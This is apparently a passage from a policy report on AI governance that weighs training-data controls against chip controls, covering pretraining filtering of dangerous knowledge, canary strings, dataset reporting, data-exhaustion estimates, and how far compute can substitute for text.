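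Filtering was also harder to undo than safeguards added after training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on related text as models with the best of those safeguards. This durability matters most for models with open weights. Further training can still restore some of the abilities filtering removes, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the relevant data may also be necessary.

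Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as their stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a page with one medical paragraph could keep the rest of its text. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model took about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On medical text, it predicted no better than an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute, or

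3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 7,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of token filtering, because it acts directly on how the model learns to predict medical text. Answering medical questions is a fairer test. After token filtering, the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

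The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. A model that can search the web could find the passage itself, so filtering works best for information that is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company running a closed model could benefit from the same effect by connecting the model to a restricted library only for users it trusts.

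*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes filtering as a choice between letting some dangerous text through and discarding text that is useful for other purposes. It proposes concentrating the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters during training, then deleting those parameters. In its experiments, this worked better than filtering when some of the text was wrongly labelled.

Filtering also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can learn from almost any part of it to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. A regulator can ask a developer to remove an identifiable body of text, but a tendency to deceive may not come from any such text.

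By 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Filtering practices still vary. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content in a new language model, and leaves more tailored detection of particular harms to future work. A law that required only "safety filtering" could therefore produce very different results at different companies.

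### Five proposals and two kinds of developer

Hausenloy and colleagues combine filtering with four other measures. How useful each one is depends largely on whether the developer wants to obey the law.

| Proposal | A cooperative developer | An uncooperative developer |
|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Finds marked documents and leaves them out | Ignores the marks or deletes them |
| Mandatory filtering | Removes dangerous text | Keeps the text, but may have to start from someone else's filtered model |
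| Dataset reporting | Gives auditors a full record | Leaves out the dataset that matters |
| Dataset security | Protects its data from thieves | Has trouble stealing protected data, but can use copies that have already leaked |
| Identity checks by vendors | Proves who it is and buys the data | Needs a front company, a careless vendor or its own data |

Text owners plant canary strings so they can find out later whether a model trained on their text. Hausenloy and colleagues propose using the strings to keep dangerous documents out of training data. The author of such a document would register its string with a regulator, which would tell developers privately, and developers would have to search their training data for the string and exclude the document. Searching for a string takes little compute and is more reliable than using a classifier to recognise dangerous material. But the scheme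 depends entirely on the developer's good faith, and a leaked list of strings would help others find the documents.

Under mandatory filtering, government agencies would set the criteria and auditors would check the results. This has a wider effect, because it can hinder people who never agreed to it. A small group that can't afford to pre-train a model has to start from one that another developer published, and if that developer filtered its data, the group starts without the missing knowledge. The benefit disappears if someone else publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

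Under the reporting proposal, developers and data vendors would tell a government auditor the size, sources and composition of their datasets, and how they filtered them. This goes further than the public summaries that European and Californian law require. But to spare small companies, the proposal would apply only to training runs above a certain cost, so it would not cover the cheap specialised models that make data controls attractive. An auditor would also have trouble noticing omissions, since proof-of-training-data is still experimental and needs the developer's cooperation.

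Cooperative developers already have a commercial reason to protect their datasets. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend the same precautions for data as for a model's parameters, such as encryption and strict limits on access. They warn that people can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, and that no established defence exists. Even so, security is one of the few measures here that can stop an uncooperative developer, provided the data hasn't leaked.

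Identity checks can also stop a developer that needs to buy data it can't easily make. Hausenloy and colleagues propose checks modelled on those that banks use to prevent money laundering. They suggest applying them particularly to large purchases, with regulators setting the thresholds. That would be a mistake for dangerous data, which may come in small collections. The type of data is a much better trigger, and they mention it as an alternative.

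None of these measures does much against an uncooperative developer that already has the data. Filtering, security and identity checks can affect such a developer only when it needs something from someone who follows the rules. Chip controls also depend on other people following the rules, but chips have far fewer suppliers.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce the measures in stages. Canary strings would come first, to measure unauthorised use, followed by reporting and identity checks. Filtering and data security would come last, and only if necessary. This order keeps initial costs low and makes sense for data already in circulation. For new and dangerous data, however, security would come much too late, because the data could leak during the first two stages.

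They also acknowledge that limits on synthetic data would apply only to systems within their framework. A model outside it could write the kind of text that regulated developers have to remove. It couldn't produce a laboratory measurement that nobody has made, although it might predict the result.

### What controllable data has in common

Data seems easiest to control when it is specific, new, expensive to produce and held by few parties. Functional data on dangerous pathogens can meet all four conditions, while a general web corpus meets none.

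The data has to be specific enough for a rule to describe it. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to name the families of viruses, types of data and quantities that belong in each tier, because scientists have struggled to apply vague standards. Controlling only specific data is also less of a burden on everyone else, since most biologists would never encounter the rules.

A government can act on new data before anyone has copied it, and if the data is expensive to make, anyone refused access will find it harder to produce a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues report that even the harmless biology and security questions and documents in the WMDP collection cost more than $200,000 to make. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* notes that biological models need accurate data validated in the laboratory, which is hard to standardise because organisms and experiments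 vary.

The number of holders matters because any one of them can leak the whole dataset. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of a leak every year. The chance that the data stays secret for five years is

0.98⁵ⁿ for *n* holders, or about 60% when *n* = 5 and 0.6% when *n* = 50

A trusted research environment improves these odds by letting hundreds of people use the data while only one institution holds it. The owner of a closed AI model lacks this advantage because its customers take the model's answers away.

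Even data that meets all four conditions is easier to keep from some people than from others. In 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy against AI-assisted biological weapons. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND concluded that limits on access may stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-equipped groups can get round them. Individuals and small groups are also the hardest to catch with compute thresholds, so data controls could add the most against them.

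A state can pay for the experiments and keep the results secret. That gives it tight control over the data, but shuts out other governments. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on such data might be able to do. They may not even know that the data exists.

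## Whether needing much data adds control that needing much compute does not give

Restrictions on pathogen data depend on what the data contains, and they could work even on a model that needs only a little of it. A separate argument for control is that present models need enormous amounts of text, which might seem to give governments a second way to find and stop dangerous training, besides the models' need for chips.

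### The argument from data hunger

A child hears roughly 100 million words while growing up, and Llama 3.1 405B, the reference case, was trained on more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because a child also learns from sight, touch and conversation, and the model learned far more facts and languages than any child does. But present models clearly learn less from each example than people do. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, predicts that this will still be true when AI systems match people at AI research.

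Training on all that text takes compute, about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token for Llama, and a government can find the chips that supply it and deny them to a developer. The argument's conclusion is that governments can see and stop the training of dangerous models because those models need so much data.

Each of these steps is roughly right for large general models, but needing much data does not add a separate source of control. An inspector could see or refuse only the chips and the buildings and power supplies around them, since the text itself is easy to hide.

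Sastry and colleagues include the volume of data, and the number of times a developer reuses it, among the factors that determine training compute. A FLOP total therefore already includes the effect of needing much data, and treating that need as a separate source of control would count it twice.

Two hypothetical changes to the Llama run show that its compute makes it visible, rather than its data. Suppose better chips and algorithms cut the compute needed for each token to a ten-thousandth. The model would still need 15.6 trillion tokens, but the run would take only 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a single server with eight H100s could finish it in two weeks without anyone noticing. Now suppose a model needed a ten-thousandth of the tokens but 10,000 times as much compute for each. Its training text would shrink to about 6 gigabytes, but it would still need a cluster as large and conspicuous as Meta's.

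The need for large amounts of data still matters because it is one reason training takes so many chips. If developers could train models on much less text without using more compute per token, chip controls would weaken too. Supporters of those controls therefore have good reason to follow research on data-efficient learning. But a second source of control is most valuable when it keeps working after the first has failed, and control over data would fail at the same time as control over chips.

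### When public text runs out

Data would give governments a separate means of control if a lack of text could hold back a developer with plenty of chips. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this is likely, because good public text is finite and its scarcity creates "natural control points". Without enough new data, a model overfits: it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text. More compute then helps less and less. A government that controlled access to data could therefore slow the growth of AI systems even where chips were plentiful.

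Hausenloy and colleagues overstate how fast the need for data grows when they say it is roughly in proportion to compute. In Meta's experiments, a hundred times the compute required only eleven or twelve times the data. But if the need keeps growing, it must eventually exceed a limited supply.

Their date for this, between 2026 and 2032, comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which the researchers revised in 2024. The revised version estimates the text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, from the number of pages and their average length:

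250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues then assume that only 10 to 40% of the text is good enough to use, and that training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much. These assumptions give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

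The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would use the whole stock, by then around 400 trillion tokens, in about 2028.

Epoch AI, where several of these researchers worked, has since become less worried about the consequences of running out of text. In *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, it still expects that the largest training runs could use up public human text before 2030, but it doesn't expect this to stop the growth of training. Images, video and audio might increase the stock of data tenfold or more, although models may not gain as much from them as from text. Models can also generate more text, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's systems were already producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

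The estimates vary too widely to support a precise rule. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, put the data available by 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a fiftyfold range.

Running out of text also gives no one control over it, because developers who have used all of it can use it again. The raw text of the indexed web would fit on about a hundred large hard drives (two petabytes), but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a run large enough to use the whole effective stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for the Llama run, that is more than 14 million H100s for 100 days. A developer would therefore need a cluster too large to hide before it met the general shortage.

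A shortage makes private archives more valuable, but the benefit goes to their owners unless the government has legal power over them. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves doubt the advantage would last. They warn that developers could generate synthetic data in secret, and that if models could learn from less data, someone could assemble a dangerous training set without attracting attention.

### How much text compute can replace

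The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion unique tokens. The two runs used the same amount of compute.

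They summarise the value of repetition in a formula. For *U* different tokens and *R* repeats after the first pass,

effective tokens = *U* + 15*U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. If the same relation held for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta could have trained it on 3.9 trillion tokens repeated four times and got nearly the same result with the same chips. In that case, a government that took away three quarters of Meta's text would have achieved very little.

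More recent measurements mostly agree about the first few passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated and fresh text on models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for those trained on 300.

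Chai and Xiong also found that when the supply of text is fixed, adding compute through a larger model or more passes over the data eventually makes predictions worse. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula puts the best result at 164 million parameters and about five passes. This is good evidence for Hausenloy and colleagues' view that a fixed supply of text can hold a developer back. But Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, and developers who are short of text can change theirs.

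In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for the best way to train a language model when text is limited but compute is not. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, models soon overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Two changes helped a lot. They raised weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling.

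Their best ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. The standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match it. They estimate that this ratio would reach 5.17 with unlimited compute, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves to infinitely large ensembles of infinitely large models. Because an ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, they also trained a single small model on the outputs of eight others and kept 83% of the improvement.

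The extra compute is enormous in relative terms. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as their tuning rule suggests, the ensemble took

5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁶) × 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter would instead give a 10-million-parameter model, trained once on the same text with 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The ensemble used about 11,000 times as much compute. Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar ratio with 100 million tokens, where the best result took around 7,000 times the compute of the usual single-pass model.

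Developers can also get more out of specialised text. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens.

Other methods bring smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict each passage both in its original form and with random tokens hidden. This takes more compute at every step, and they estimate that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats such methods as competing ways to use compute once natural text has run out.

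None of this shows how well developers can substitute compute for data at the frontier. Kim and colleagues expect their data savings to persist with more text, but they fitted their curves to only four dataset sizes, the largest of which had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama's training set. There is strong evidence that a large developer could lose half or even three quarters of its text without much harm, but much weaker evidence that it could lose nine tenths.

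*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data, rather than compute, "the true limiting factor", because developers can always add chips or train for longer. That assumption may be sensible for a wealthy company planning its research, but it is a poor one for a government choosing what to control, since a developer under chip restrictions can't add chips whenever it likes.

### Whether a shortage strengthens chip controls

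If developers use compute to make up for a shortage of text, the shortage should make them more dependent on chips. Epoch AI makes this point about synthetic data for reasoning, which takes compute to generate and score as well as to train on.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how little human-written text such training can use. Epoch AI estimates that the training generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. The estimate of trillions looks high, because at the 8,000 tokens per attempt assumed earlier, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would come to about 42 billion tokens. Even that is hundreds or thousands of times as much text as people supplied.

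But a small run may still be small after its compute is multiplied. Muennighoff and colleagues' best result on 100 million tokens would take about 20 hours on one H100, even with a 7,000-fold increase in compute. Kim and colleagues' ensemble would take about four days. A data shortage helps an inspector only when the run was already large enough to find, or when the extra compute makes it that large.

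Better methods also reduce the extra compute needed when data is scarce. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied sparse models, in which most of the connections between artificial neurons are missing. When text was limited and the models had to train on it repeatedly, the best sparse models matched ordinary ones with about a tenth to an eighth as many training operations. Results like this could cancel much of the benefit that chip controls get from a data shortage.

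The effect therefore depends on how many chips a developer has. Suppose that losing some of its text triples the compute a developer needs to train a model. A developer with ten times the compute it originally needed can still train the model, and one with half could not have trained it anyway. The loss stops only developers with between one and three times the original requirement, and only because their chips are limited.

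### Four kinds of learner

A system's needs for compute and outside data can vary separately, which gives four combinations of high and low need. Outside data here means material from people or the physical world, not games or answers that a system generates for itself.

| Example | Outside data | Compute | Control most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Much | Much | Chips |
| AlphaZero | Little | Much | Chips |
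| Qwen3-8B | Much | Comparatively little | Neither works well |
| s1 | Little | Little | Access to particular data, if it is rare |

Llama 3.1 405B needed large amounts of both data and compute, but only its chips were hard to get and easy to see. AlphaZero learned from self-play, so only a shortage of chips would have held it back. It was a large project for its time, but it falls below current compute thresholds.

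Examples of systems that learn from much data with little compute are the hardest to find, because a model has to process every token it learns from. Qwen3-8B, one of the nearest modern cases, would take about seven weeks to train on a thousand H100s. That is still a sizeable cluster, but the run falls well below the European Union's compute threshold. A token limit that covered it would also cover many harmless models. The scarcity of more extreme examples is further evidence that data and compute requirements largely measure the same thing.

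Fine-tuning the s1 model on 1,000 worked answers took so little data and compute that no practical limit on chips or on the amount of data would have prevented it. If a developer could fine-tune a model on dangerous material with equally little, a regulator would have to keep the material itself from the developer. These amounts cover only the last stage of training, however, since s1 started from a published model that had already used a great deal of both data and compute.

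The best control for s1 is limiting access to a particular kind of data, and this would still be true if models needed far less data. Limiting the volume of text is not the best control for any of the four.

### Text that repetition can't replace

Forethought distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short on quantity needs more examples like those it already has. One short on quality needs better demonstrations of the same skills, and one short on coverage needs knowledge or skills that its dataset doesn't contain.

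Compute is a good substitute for quantity of data, as the experiments with repeated text show. It can sometimes improve quality too, since a model can spend longer on a demonstration or learn from scored attempts. It is a much poorer substitute for missing knowledge. The main tests of repeated text measured how well models predicted other text from the same kind of source, so they are not evidence that a model could learn an unpublished laboratory result by training on ordinary web pages twenty times.

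Epoch AI uses the example of AlphaFold, whose developers needed databases of protein structures that other scientists had determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects specialist data to matter most when a model can't learn the same thing from other sources, and when collecting the data takes unusual knowledge or equipment. Rare data on dangerous pathogens fits that description.

Control over such data doesn't depend on models needing a lot of data in the way the original argument claims. A human chemist learns from very few examples but still can't know the result of an experiment nobody has told them about. Present models' inefficiency may help a little, because a small leak is less useful to them. If a model needs 10,000 measurements to learn what a person could learn from 100, a stolen sample of 100 may do no harm. Chips don't provide this advantage, but it is modest because thieves often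 copy the whole file.

### Records as a check on declared compute

Data can also help an inspector understand what a cluster has been doing. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this takes

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If 16,384 H100s ran for 67 days at the speed assumed earlier, they could have done 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations unaccounted for would be enough to train the same model on nearly 11 trillion more tokens, or to train another model that the company hasn't mentioned.

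The company could reply that its chips ran slowly, but this would explain the whole gap only if the chips had averaged about an eighth of their peak speed, which would be suspicious. A twofold gap would be much easier to explain away, because efficiency varies considerably between runs. The check is therefore better at finding a large hidden project than a small one.

Comparing chip time with the declared number of tokens also can't show what those tokens contained. A false record of 15.6 trillion harmless tokens would still match the chip time, and exposing it would take something like proof-of-training-data. The inspector must also know about the cluster before making the comparison. Dataset reports can make monitoring of known chips more informative, but they don't reveal hidden ones.

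### What a second barrier must catch

Even a weak control on data could be worth having if it caught projects that chip monitoring missed. How much it adds depends on the overlap between the two:

share caught = share caught by chips + share missed by chips × chance that the data control catches a missed project

A control's overall success rate can be misleading. Suppose chip monitoring catches 80 of 100 dangerous projects.

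| Second control | Projects it would catch on its own | Projects it catches among the 20 missed | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large datasets | 70 | 1 | 81 |
| A control unrelated to chip monitoring | 70 | 14 | 94 |
| Identity checks for buyers of dangerous laboratory data | 12 | 10 | 90 |

Reports on very large datasets would catch 70 projects, but chip monitors would already have caught all but one of them, because projects with enormous datasets usually have large clusters too. Together, the two methods would catch 81 projects. Someone who treated the need for data as a separate source of control, unrelated to the need for compute, would wrongly expect them to catch 94.

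Identity checks for buyers of laboratory data would catch only 12 projects on their own, but chip monitoring would probably miss ten of those because they involve small specialised models.

A second control also produces false alarms. If there are 10,000 harmless projects and each control wrongly flags 1% of them, adding the second leads to roughly 100 more investigations. That may be acceptable if it catches ten more dangerous projects, but it is hard to justify if it catches only one.

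Developers would respond to whatever the government monitored. If inspectors watched only large clusters, more of the people trying to avoid inspection would turn to fine-tuning and small specialised models. The 20 missed projects could become 40, and a control on the data they need would be more useful than it first appeared.

### A learner that needs little data

Suppose a future system needed only the 100 million words that a child hears to learn as much as Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 130 million tokens, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on any phone, so restricting the amount of text would be pointless. Chip controls might still work, depending on how the system learned so efficiently.

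It might do so by thinking much harder about each sentence, for example by comparing many interpretations or writing its own exercises. If its training took as much compute as Llama's, it would use

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (130 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per token

or about 120,000 times as much as Llama did. The developer would still need thousands of chips for months, and a government could find and refuse them as it can today. Kim and colleagues' results are a small step in this direction, because their methods save text by using more compute. They are nowhere near the efficiency of a child.

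Forethought expects AI systems to discover far more efficient ways of learning once they can do most AI research themselves. It suggests these could come from better training algorithms, synthetic data, systems that learn during use, or an entirely new approach. The search would probably take a lot of compute, so chip monitoring might show which companies could do it. But once one company succeeded, others could copy the method.

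The hardest case is a method that needs little data and little compute. If a model with a billion parameters could learn enough from ten passes over the child's 130 million tokens, training would take

6 × 10⁹ × (1.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100 could do that in about five and a half hours. An inspector could not detect it from either the chips or the amount of text. Controlling the compute needed to run the finished model would also be difficult. From past price trends, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a fixed budget can run a model effectively nine times as large each year.

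Such a system would still need to learn what its text didn't cover, including the details of most jobs. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they could provide about 300 years of experience in four months. Companies could refuse to share such recordings, although Forethought expects high payments and pressure from competitors to persuade many of them. A government could also restrict access to rare laboratory results. But text that teaches general skills such as programming is already on hard drives worldwide, and a system this efficient would need only a tiny part of it.
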